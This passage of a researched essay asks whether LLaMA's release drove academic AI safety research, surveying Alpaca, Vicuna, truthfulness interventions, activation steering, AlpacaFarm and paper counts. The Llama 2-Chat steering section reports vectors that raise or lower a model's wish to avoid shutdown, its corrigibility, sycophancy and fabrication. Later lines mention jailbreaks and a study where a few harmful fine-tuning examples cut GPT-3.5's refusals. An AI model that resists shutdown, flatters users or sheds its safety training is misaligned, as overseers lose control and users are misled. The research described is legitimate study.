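2. They showed some of these to text-davinci-003 and had it write more. This produced 52,000 different instructions with responses, for less than $500.
3. They trained LLaMA-7B to imitate the responses. This took three hours on eight A100s and cost less than $100.

Five student members of the team then compared Alpaca's answers with text-davinci-003's, without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. It did worse in a larger test in *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a study by many of the same people. Crowdworkers judged answers to 805 instructions from several sources and preferred Alpaca to text-davinci-003 only 40.7% of the time. They preferred the base LLaMA-7B 6.5% of the time, so the tuning had still made a large difference. A version trained on 10,000 of Alpaca's 52,000 examples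 won 44.3% of its comparisons, which suggests that most of the examples were unnecessary.

Alpaca also hallucinated, apparently more often than text-davinci-003. In one answer it gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which it has not been since 1974. Stanford took down the public demo within a week because of its cost and weak content filters, but left the code online.

#### Did it have to be LLaMA?

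Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of Alpaca's creators, thought much of its performance came from LLaMA and that "the base language model is still a key bottleneck", according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023). But Databricks turned GPT-J into a rough assistant using Alpaca's 52,000 examples, so the method did not depend on LLaMA. That method, self-instruct, had appeared only about two months before LLaMA, which left little time for anyone to try it on GPT-J first.

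The complaint about accessible models was fair if it meant models for open-ended requests. Flan-T5 was easy to download and scored higher than LLaMA-7B on some measures of knowledge, but it was trained largely on short tasks with known answers. Anyone could use text-davinci-003 through OpenAI's API. Academics had lacked a model that both handled open-ended requests and allowed white-box access.

### Vicuna and its borrowed conversations

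Vicuna, released on 30 March 2023, was trained on whole conversations, rather than on single questions and answers as Alpaca was. Students and faculty at UC Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, Stanford, UC San Diego and MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, collected about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had posted on the website ShareGPT (LMSYS, *Vicuna*, 2023). They also raised the amount of text the model could handle at once from Alpaca's 512 tokens to 2,048, so that it could follow longer exchanges. Training the 13-billion-parameter version took a day on eight A100s and cost about $300.

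The team tested Vicuna by having GPT-4 score its answers to 80 questions on a ten-point scale. GPT-4 rated them above LLaMA's and Alpaca's on more than 90% of the questions, and Vicuna's total score was 92% of ChatGPT's. The team called this evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and noted that GPT-4 was poor at judging answers about mathematics and code. Vicuna was also weak at reasoning and mathematics, and the team had done little to make it safe. LMSYS released the weights and code but not the training conversations.

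Alpaca and Vicuna learned to respond like assistants by training on the outputs of closed OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 for Alpaca and ChatGPT for Vicuna. OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models' outputs to build competing models, and Stanford gave this as one reason for restricting Alpaca to academic research.

This dependence also limits what researchers can conclude from studying the two assistants. Neither went through RLHF. If Vicuna flatters a user, it may have copied the habit from ChatGPT's conversations, so the flattery is poor evidence of what RLHF does to a model. Researchers who wanted to know how such habits arise still had to do the preference training themselves or find a model that had already been through it.

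### Making the models more truthful

Burns and colleagues had used contrast-consistent search to read possible signs of truth inside GPT-J and other models. Five Harvard researchers then tried to make a model's answers more truthful by changing its internal signals (Li, Patel et al., 2023, *Inference-Time Intervention*).

"Inference-Time Intervention" studied LLaMA-7B using TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. It first trained a simple probe on the output of each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to distinguish true answers from false ones. Most heads were of little use, but the best probe was right 83.3% of the time. The probes were about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's own written answers, so the model seemed to contain information that its answers did not reflect.

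Next they chose the 48 heads with the best probes. While the model wrote an answer, they changed each of these heads' output x to

x′ = x + ασθ

Here θ is the direction from the average output for false answers to the average output for true ones, σ is how much the head's output normally varies in that direction, and α sets the strength of the push. The model's weights do not change. For the results in the table, each question was tested using directions found without that question's answers. The score is the share of answers that were true multiplied by the share that were informative.

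| Model | Score before | Score after | True before | True after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5% | 42.3% | 31.6% | 45.1% |
| Alpaca | 32.5% | 65.1% | 32.7% | 66.6% |
| Vicuna | 51.5% | 74.0% | 55.6% | 88.6% |

Part of Vicuna's gain in truthfulness came from giving fewer informative answers. Dividing the score by the share of true answers gives an informative share of about 93% before the change and 84% after it. Alpaca's share hardly fell. Lin and colleagues' automatic judge marked the answers, and when Li and colleagues checked some of LLaMA's by hand, they found that the judge slightly overestimated truthfulness.

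For the base LLaMA, putting solved questions in the prompt was simpler than the intervention and worked better. It raised the model's score to 49.5%, compared with 43.5% for the intervention when both used the same small share of the questions. Using both together gave 51.4%. The intervention also slightly improved LLaMA's results on three other knowledge tests without any new adjustment, so its benefits were not limited to TruthfulQA.

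The study also tested the direction that contrast-consistent search finds. Pushing LLaMA in that direction gave a score of 33.4%, barely better than the 31.2% from a random direction. However, contrast-consistent search is meant for questions that nobody can answer reliably, while the Harvard method needs answers that people have already marked as true or false. The Harvard method is therefore less relevant to supervising systems that know more than their users, but it provides better evidence that the directions it finds affect what the model writes.

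Researchers could have done the first part of this work with GPT-J. Li and colleagues wrote that the method suits any GPT-style model with accessible internals, and TruthfulQA had been available since 2021. Burns and colleagues had found a similar gap between GPT-J's answers and what a probe could read from its internal vectors. But the largest improvements were in Alpaca and Vicuna. Researchers could have run a similar test on BLOOMZ, an instruction-following model, in late 2022, but nobody knows whether it would have improved as much.

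### Steering behaviour with a vector

A related method began on GPT-2 XL, even though its inventors published it months after LLaMA's release. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, took two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and recorded the model's internal vectors for each at a chosen layer. They then added the difference to the vectors for a new prompt:

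h′ = h + c(h₊ − h₋)

where h₊ and h₋ come from the two contrasting prompts and c sets the strength. Given "I hate you because", the steered model continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". With a vector for weddings added at the best layer, GPT-2 XL used wedding-related words in more than 90% of its texts, compared with about 2% normally.

The steering method needs no training and only one pair of prompts, so people could try out new vectors quickly. Later experiments used it to reduce toxicity. It lowered the average toxicity score of the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT from 0.134 to 0.112, slightly below the 0.114 of an unsteered LLaMA-3 model from 2024, but made OPT's text less fluent. Steering lowered the LLaMA-3 model's score less, to 0.108.

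#### From GPT-2 XL to Llama 2-Chat

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2-Chat, the first of these models that its own developer had trained with RLHF. Researchers could now test the robustness of refusals that a model had learned from its developer's safety training. They could also look for the internal mechanisms behind behaviors that worry people in more capable assistants.

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, did this for seven kinds of behaviour. The group included researchers from Anthropic, Harvard, the University of Göttingen and a research centre at UC Berkeley. They considered the earlier method unreliable because it didn't work for every behaviour and depended on the wording of the prompts. They replaced its single pair of prompts with hundreds of pairs, made from multiple-choice questions about each behaviour. One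 question was whether the model consents to its developers' wish to make it speak more informally. The two prompts in each pair were identical except for the last letter, A or B, which selected the answer with the behaviour in one prompt and the answer without it in the other. The researchers averaged the differences between the model's internal vectors for the two prompts, which cancels out much of what is peculiar to a single question.

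The table shows the effect on the 13-billion-parameter model. Each figure is the average probability the model gave to the answer that showed the behaviour, across 50 new questions.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting changes to itself (corrigibility) | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Wanting to avoid being shut down or replaced | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
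| Making things up | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Agreeing with the user (sycophancy) | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Sycophancy was the exception, since adding the vector slightly reduced it. In longer answers written by the 7-billion-parameter model, the sycophancy vector had the expected effect, but it was weak. GPT-4's average rating rose from 0.58 to 1.26 on what was meant to be a ten-point scale. Steering did little damage to general ability on an easier, two-option version of MMLU. The 13-billion-parameter model gave the right answer a probability of 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with the various vectors.

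Panickssery and colleagues calculated vectors from the base version of Llama 2 and added them to Llama 2-Chat, an experiment that would have been hard to do with any earlier open model. The vectors worked there too, especially in layers 10 to 15 of the 7-billion-parameter model. RLHF had evidently changed the model's answers without completely reorganising how its middle layers represented these behaviours. The experiment required a base model and a general assistant that the same developer had made from it with RLHF. CarperAI had applied RLHF to GPT-J by January 2023, but only for summarising Reddit posts. BLOOM and BLOOMZ were a matching pair, but BLOOMZ was trained on instructions and responses instead of human preferences.

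Researchers could therefore invent the method with GPT-2 XL, but they needed a model like Llama 2-Chat to study an assistant's attitudes. They were still refining these techniques in 2026, when *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* appeared.

### How Alpaca follows an instruction

Wang and colleagues found a circuit in GPT-2 small that explains how the model completes a sentence. Wu, Geiger and colleagues at Stanford wanted to explain how a model carries out an instruction. In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), they told Alpaca to say yes if an item's cost was between two given amounts and no otherwise. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time.

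The researchers wrote down four procedures that would solve the task. In the simplest, the model checks whether the price is above the lower limit, stores the result, and later combines it with a check against the upper limit. To test for this, they ran Alpaca on two prompts and copied part of an internal vector from the second run into the first. For example, the first prompt might give a range of $2.50 to $7.50 and a price of $1.50, so the right answer is no. The second might give a range of $3.50 to $8.50 and a price of $9.50, which is above the lower limit. If the copied part holds the result of the lower-limit check, Alpaca should now output yes for the first prompt, because $1.50 is also below the upper limit of $7.50.

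A stored answer may be spread across many of the 4,096 numbers in a vector. The method therefore learns a rotation that lines the answer up with a small set of coordinates, and learns how many coordinates to copy. The score is how often Alpaca's answer after a copy matches the procedure's prediction.

| Proposed procedure | Best score |
|---|---|
| Check the lower limit, then combine with the upper limit | 0.90 |
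| Check both limits separately, then combine | 0.86 |
| Store the range as a single item | 0.72 |
| Find the middle of the range and measure the distance from it | 0.70 |

The first two procedures fit Alpaca much better than the others. They still fit well when Wu and colleagues changed the range, added an irrelevant sentence before the instruction, or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no".

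These checks were important because the search is flexible enough to find meaningless patterns. When the group applied it to a version of LLaMA-7B with random weights, which could not do the task, scores reached 0.69, about the same as always predicting the most common answer. The scores fell to zero on the changed prompts. The low scores in the table should therefore not count as partial support for the last two procedures.

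The paper gives unusually direct evidence on whether GPT-J could have been used for this work. Wu and colleagues tried several kinds of reasoning task on a version of GPT-J tuned on Alpaca's examples, as well as on Vicuna and other assistants, and "mostly struggled to find tasks they could do well". They needed a task the model could do because they were looking for the procedure it used to succeed. Even Alpaca managed the price task only when the range was neither too narrow nor too wide. They did not publish GPT-J's results on that task, so it may have been able to do it, but models of this size were clearly barely capable enough for the research.

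The method would have worked on older models. Wu and colleagues said it could run on BLOOM, with the model split across several processors. Each experiment on Alpaca took about an hour and a half on one A100. They struggled to find an open model that could reason through an instruction in several steps, and LLaMA only partly solved this problem.

### Comparing training methods with simulated people

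The cost of human judgements was another obstacle to studying assistants. AlpacaFarm, a project at Stanford and the University of Toronto, replaced most of the human judges with closed models. Dubois and colleagues wrote 13 prompts for OpenAI's models, each creating a simulated judge with its own tendencies, and had these judges choose the better answer in each pair. A thousand judgements cost $6, compared with $300 from crowdworkers. The simulated judges agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another person.

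To test whether such judgements lead to the right conclusions, they trained models with several methods, all starting from a LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 10,000 of Alpaca's examples. They first used simulated judgements, then repeated the more promising methods with 10,000 human comparisons that cost $3,000. The table shows how often judges preferred each model's answers to those of text-davinci-003. Both the training and the final judgements were simulated in the first column and human in the second.

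| Method | Simulated judges | People |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| DPO | 46.8% | – |
| Write 1,024 answers and keep the one with the highest reward | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Train on the best of several answers | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Starting model, no preference training | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Quark | 35.6% | – |
| Mark answers as good or bad, then ask for good ones | 32.4% | – |

The methods rank in the same order in both columns. The rank correlation was 0.98 across all the models in the study, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, and 0.94 across only the models the group had trained itself.

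The cheap judges had to imitate human inconsistency to be useful. A model that trains for too long on a reward learned from people's inconsistent choices starts to get worse, and Dubois and colleagues reproduced this decline by reversing a quarter of the simulated choices at random. When they used a single, consistent GPT-4 judge instead, the decline disappeared, so researchers relying on that judge would have trained for too long. However, the consistent judge produced a better assistant, which people preferred to text-davinci-003 50% of the time, compared with 43% for the model trained with the noisy judges.

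Both kinds of judge also liked long answers. Keeping the best of 16 answers raised the average length from 278 to 570 characters. People even preferred the PPO model to ChatGPT, but the researchers had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, and they did not think their small model was really better.

The comparison of Quark with PPO matters most for judging the earlier open models. Lu and colleagues had found Quark slightly better than PPO at reducing toxicity in GPT-2 large, at least by automatic scores. On AlpacaFarm's ordinary requests, a variant of Quark did no better than the model it started from, while PPO did best. The two studies differ in task, model and reward, so the base model may not explain the reversal. Still, the reversal shows that ranking methods on a narrow task with GPT-2 could mislead someone who wanted to train an assistant.

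A group could have made a similar comparison with GPT-J if it had instruction data and judges. In 2022 it could have used Anthropic's published conversations, as CarperAI and its collaborators later did with EleutherAI's models. T0 or Flan-T5 would have been a less suitable starting point because their answers were short. The cheap simulation would have been harder to run earlier because it needed judges far stronger than the model being trained. AlpacaFarm's judges included GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. LLaMA's contribution is hard to isolate because every model that Dubois and colleagues trained started from LLaMA-7B.

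## Do paper counts show a turning point, and what else changed?

Safety research grew quickly after 2022, with the sharpest jump at the main machine-learning conferences in 2024. LLaMA may have contributed by opening the field to universities, but the timing fits other explanations about as well, because ChatGPT, cheaper access to OpenAI's models and new research grants all arrived within about a year of LLaMA. Two surveys of how researchers used open models show a less abrupt change.

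### How fast did safety research grow?

The most detailed yearly count comes from *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post used a language model to read the title and abstract of every paper accepted at three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and pick out those on misalignment and the safety of advanced AI.

| Conference year | Papers on safety | Safety as a share of all papers | All papers accepted |
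|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

The number of safety papers doubled in 2023 and then grew 3.7-fold in 2024, to 370. If it had grown only as fast as the conferences after 2022, there would have been about 86 in 2024.

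Conference years show only roughly when research began. ICLR and ICML stopped taking papers for 2023 before Meta released LLaMA, and NeurIPS stopped less than three months afterwards. A few early LLaMA studies still appeared at the 2023 conferences, including the Stanford study of how Alpaca follows an instruction. 2024 was the first year in which researchers at all three conferences had had LLaMA for more than a few months. It was also the first year in which all of them had seen ChatGPT before submitting, so we can't use the jump in paper counts to separate the effects of the two releases, which came three months apart.

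The counts also depend on how the post defines safety research. It classes truthfulness, and ethics and fairness, separately from safety, so it would probably not count TruthfulQA or the early studies of stereotypes in GPT-2. That lowers the figures for the years when academics were using GPT-2 for this kind of work. The post also leaves out workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, which it describes as a large part of safety research. The logit lens, for example, first appeared in a blog post.

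Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found a similar rise across 69,290 papers at ten conferences, three of them devoted to ethics and society. The share of papers on safety grew from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 and overtook the share on ethics. Silva defined safety as aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and put discrimination and loss of privacy under ethics. Silva mainly argues that this common division leaves racial harm out of what the field calls safety, and found that only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

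A much broader definition gives an earlier start. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) trained a classifier to find articles on anything commonly linked to AI safety or security. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that there were about 45,000 such articles from 2018 to 2023, with growth of 312% over the period and an especially big jump in 2023. But the number was rising steeply before 2023. An earlier version of the count went from about 1,800 articles in 2017 to over 7,000 in 2022, according to DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024). *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) had already reported a significant increase since 2015.

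The broad count had been rising for years before its growth sped up, while the narrow counts were tiny until 2022 and then grew rapidly. There is therefore less reason to see 2023 as the beginning of alignment research if the field is defined broadly.

These counts also cover all authors, not just academics. Universities clearly contributed a lot. In ETO's *AI safety*, which covers 2019 to 2024, seven of the ten organisations with the most articles were universities and one was a national academy. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) counted papers from January 2020 to March 2025 on making generative AI safer or more reliable, whether before or after its release to users. They found 795 from six American universities and 383 from five leading AI companies. Those totals do not show when academics became so productive.

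### How many papers needed the weights?

A count of safety papers does not show whether the research depended on open models. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also at Georgetown, examined this more directly in *The Use of Open Models in Research*. They chose eight families of open models, searched for papers that named one in the title or abstract, and reviewed up to 100 of the most-cited papers for each family. They counted a paper as needing the weights if its authors did something with the model that they could not have done through a company's website or API, which excluded sending prompts and reading the replies.

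By this test, 49 of the 100 papers on GPT-2 needed the weights, compared with 58 for Llama 2, 50 for Llama 3 and 66 for the French company Mistral's models. Researchers evidently worked on GPT-2 directly about as often as on these later models. The nine-point gap between GPT-2 and Llama 2 means little, because it could easily arise by chance in random samples of this size, and the most-cited papers are not a random sample. The other 51 GPT-2 papers are not necessarily studies that researchers could have done through an API, since many of the papers that failed the test only mentioned a model and did not use it.

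Papers naming Llama 2 accumulated about twice as fast as papers naming GPT-2. By September 2024, five and a half years after GPT-2's release, CSET's database held 1,163 papers that named it in the title or abstract and had at least two citations. It held 522 such papers for Llama 2, which had been out for 14 months. These counts include papers that only mentioned the models, and there were many more AI researchers in 2023 than in 2019.

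Much of the research was not about safety. Across all eight families, 67% of the papers that needed weights used them for fine-tuning, often to teach a model a subject such as chemistry or medicine. Compressing a model and examining its internals each accounted for 27%, and some papers did more than one of these things. Two of the most influential GPT-2 papers in the report were about efficiency. One introduced a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources in 2021, and the other sped up the attention calculation in 2022.

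Some of the papers on later models did concern safety. One dealt with safety training, which GPT-2 never had. Researchers in Singapore found layers in Llama 2 and Mistral models that were critical to safety, and edited those layers to make the models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around that training.

Miller and colleagues studied what open weights are useful for, and their sample cannot show when academic safety research began to grow quickly. They chose models by downloads and leaderboard appearances, which excluded GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B, OPT, BLOOM and even the first LLaMA. Ranking papers by citations also favours older ones. CSET has put its list of papers and annotations online, so someone could sort the 49 GPT-2 papers by year and topic to count how many of the best-known safety studies needed GPT-2's weights before 2023. Yearly totals would still be unreliable,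 because the list omits the other 1,063 papers that named GPT-2.

### Did interpretability researchers move to better models?

If weak models had been holding interpretability back, researchers should have switched to better ones when they appeared. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) checked this using 184 papers on the internals of open models. They took the papers from the references of a 2024 review of interpretability research and looked up the MMLU score of the largest model each paper studied.

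Of the papers published since February 2023, when LLaMA was released, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40%, although much better open models were available for most of this period. The median newly released open model also grew relative to the median model in the papers, from 2.7 times its size in 2019 and 2020 to 10.3 times by 2024.

Most researchers could have studied stronger models but still chose weak ones, which is good evidence that capability was not the main limit on interpretability research. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspected that hardware and engineering were part of the reason, since a very large model has to run across many graphics cards and the experiment's code has to work with all of them. They were presenting a shared service meant to solve this problem, so they had an interest in that explanation. Researchers were also familiar with GPT-2, which was another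 reason to keep using it.

LLaMA-7B scores about 35%, so a group that replaced GPT-J with it would still fall below the 40% line, as would a group that kept using GPT-2. The 60.6% may therefore include some researchers who thought LLaMA-7B a real improvement, so it is not the share who ignored LLaMA. It also includes papers that appeared soon after February 2023 and were based mostly on earlier experiments.

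But the figure may also understate reliance on small models, because the survey records only the largest model in each paper. A study that used GPT-2 for nearly everything and checked one result on a 70-billion-parameter model counts as a study of the larger model.

The remaining 39.4% of papers studied at least one model that scored 40% or more, a threshold that BLOOM and the 66-billion-parameter OPT narrowly missed. Some of these studies probably needed the extra ability, for example to explain how a model carries out an instruction. Others may have used a newer model because reviewers expected it. The survey records only which models people used, so it can't distinguish between these reasons.

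Interpretability accounts for a large part of the growth in safety research. It is the biggest topic in *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers. In 2023 it overtook adversarial robustness, the study of inputs designed to make models fail. If most interpretability research could be done with weak models, LLaMA's greater ability is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

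### What else changed?

At least four other developments could have increased academic safety research around the same time. Each would leave a somewhat different pattern in the papers.

| Possible cause | When it happened | What should have grown |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA and its assistants | From February 2023 | Studies that change or examine a capable model, especially an assistant |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | Safety research of every kind, starting before LLaMA |
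| Cheap API access to tuned models | January 2022 to March 2023 | Studies that only need to send prompts |
| New grants | Mostly from 2023 | Papers by people with grants, after a delay of a year or more |
| General growth in language-model research | Throughout | Safety papers in step with other language-model papers |

#### ChatGPT

ChatGPT gave researchers a new reason to care about how assistants behaved, whether or not they could download one. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), a study of the history of language-processing research, describes the excitement and scrutiny ChatGPT brought to the field.

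The conference data offer some support for this explanation. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to an established safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. Most of the growth therefore came from people outside the established safety community, as we would expect if ChatGPT had drawn newcomers in. But newcomers need models to study, so this is also compatible with LLaMA having played an important role.

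#### Cheap API access

OpenAI made its instruction-following models the default on its API in January 2022. On 1 March 2023, five days after Meta announced LLaMA, OpenAI added the model behind ChatGPT to the API at a tenth of the price of text-davinci-003. Academics who only needed to test an assistant's answers could then use a better and cheaper model without running one themselves.

Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, identified 157,446 papers from all fields that used language models between January 2023 and June 2026. Among papers that used a single model family, 80.9% used OpenAI's GPT family in 2023. By 2026, GPT's share had fallen to 44.2%, while open-weight families had reached 44.0%. Much of the later open-weight growth came from Chinese models such as Qwen. Llama's share peaked at 12.0% in 2025.

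AI researchers used different models from scientists in general. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) looked at papers on large general-purpose models and found that LLaMA models were used most often. A chemist labelling text can use any convenient model, but retraining a model requires its weights. Some alignment researchers need weights and others need only a model's answers, so neither study gives a figure for them.

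Miller and colleagues found the same division. They identified 129 papers that used GPT-4 or Claude 3, and all of them involved prompting. A separate search found eight papers that fine-tuned OpenAI models through the company's API, one of which bears directly on safety. In that study, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused fewer harmful requests after being fine-tuned on a handful of harmful examples. The study repeated the experiment on Llama 2. The API was sufficient because the experiment needed little data and no access to the model's internals, so even some studies that changed an assistant's training did not depend on open weights.

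#### Grants

Some alignment funding had already reached universities, but new programmes made more available in 2023. The US National Science Foundation invited applications to a $20 million programme on safe machine-learning systems, with much of the money coming from Open Philanthropy. In December, OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for alignment research by academics and others.

These grants came too late to explain the papers of 2023, but they could have contributed to those of 2024 and 2025. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* suggests that dedicated funding played a fairly small part. Open Philanthropy, by far the most often credited philanthropic funder, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 of the roughly 2,300 safety papers. The search covered a chosen list of organisations and missed some credits, so 120 is a minimum. The count would also miss researchers who applied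 for a grant, did not get one, and still stayed in the field.

#### General growth

AI research has been expanding for a long time. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counted 1,206 papers at five leading conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. Safety research grew far faster than that after 2022, so the conferences' growth explains only a little of the increase in safety papers.

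Growth in language-model research specifically is a stronger alternative explanation. After ChatGPT, many people who had worked on images or translation began to study large language models, and some would have written about safety even if interest in safety had not changed. Testing this would require comparing safety papers with other language-model papers instead of with all papers at the conference. Some authors may also have started to describe work on reliability as safety once the term became popular, and a classifier that reads only titles and abstracts would count that as growth.

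### How could someone separate the causes?

A better test would compare studies that need weights with studies that need only an API. Let W be the number of safety papers in a year that need weights and A the number that need only an API. The relative growth between 2022 and 2024 is

(W₂₀₂₄ / W₂₀₂₂) / (A₂₀₂₄ / A₂₀₂₂)

Suppose papers needing weights rose from 20 to 120 while papers needing only an API rose from 10 to 30. The first group grew sixfold and the second threefold, so the ratio of their growth is 2. A ratio well above 1 would suggest that open models made a difference beyond the general rise in interest, while a ratio near 1 would suggest a shared cause, such as ChatGPT.

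However, cheap API access would have raised A at the same time, which could hide a real effect of LLaMA. Open weights were also nothing new in 2023. It would therefore be better to compare three groups:

1. Studies that need the weights of a capable assistant, such as an attempt to find where Llama 2-Chat represents flattery.
2. Studies of assistants that need only prompts and answers, such as a test of whether ChatGPT flatters its users.
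3. Studies that need weights but could use GPT-2 or GPT-J, such as a new method for finding circuits.

If LLaMA-class models were the main cause, the first group should have grown faster than the other two. If ChatGPT made people curious about assistants, studies that only prompted assistants should have grown as fast as the first group. Grants for interpretability would have increased the number of papers in the third group too.

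Anyone sorting the papers would have to judge what model access each study needed, which often differs from what its authors used. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that a closed model is enough to prove that some behaviour is possible, but useless for studying a model's internal mechanisms. Measuring behaviour falls in between, because an API allows it but the company may change the model without notice. On one test of recognising prime numbers, scores for OpenAI's models changed by up to 60% between March and June 2023. A strict judge might say that a study that measured behaviour needed open weights to be reliable, while a lenient one would say that an API was enough, so the paper count could depend on which rule they followed.

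The comparison should use the date each paper first appeared online, since many appear months before their conference. The weeks between ChatGPT's release and LLaMA's would be especially interesting, though few groups finish a study that quickly. Bucknall and Trager's 66 papers are already sorted by type of access and could supply some of the data from before LLaMA, though they overrepresent the big labs.

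Even a careful comparison could not fully separate LLaMA's effect from that of the closed models, because Alpaca and Vicuna were both trained on output from OpenAI's models. Without that output, LLaMA would still have given universities a better base model in early 2023, but they would have needed another source of examples to turn it into an assistant.
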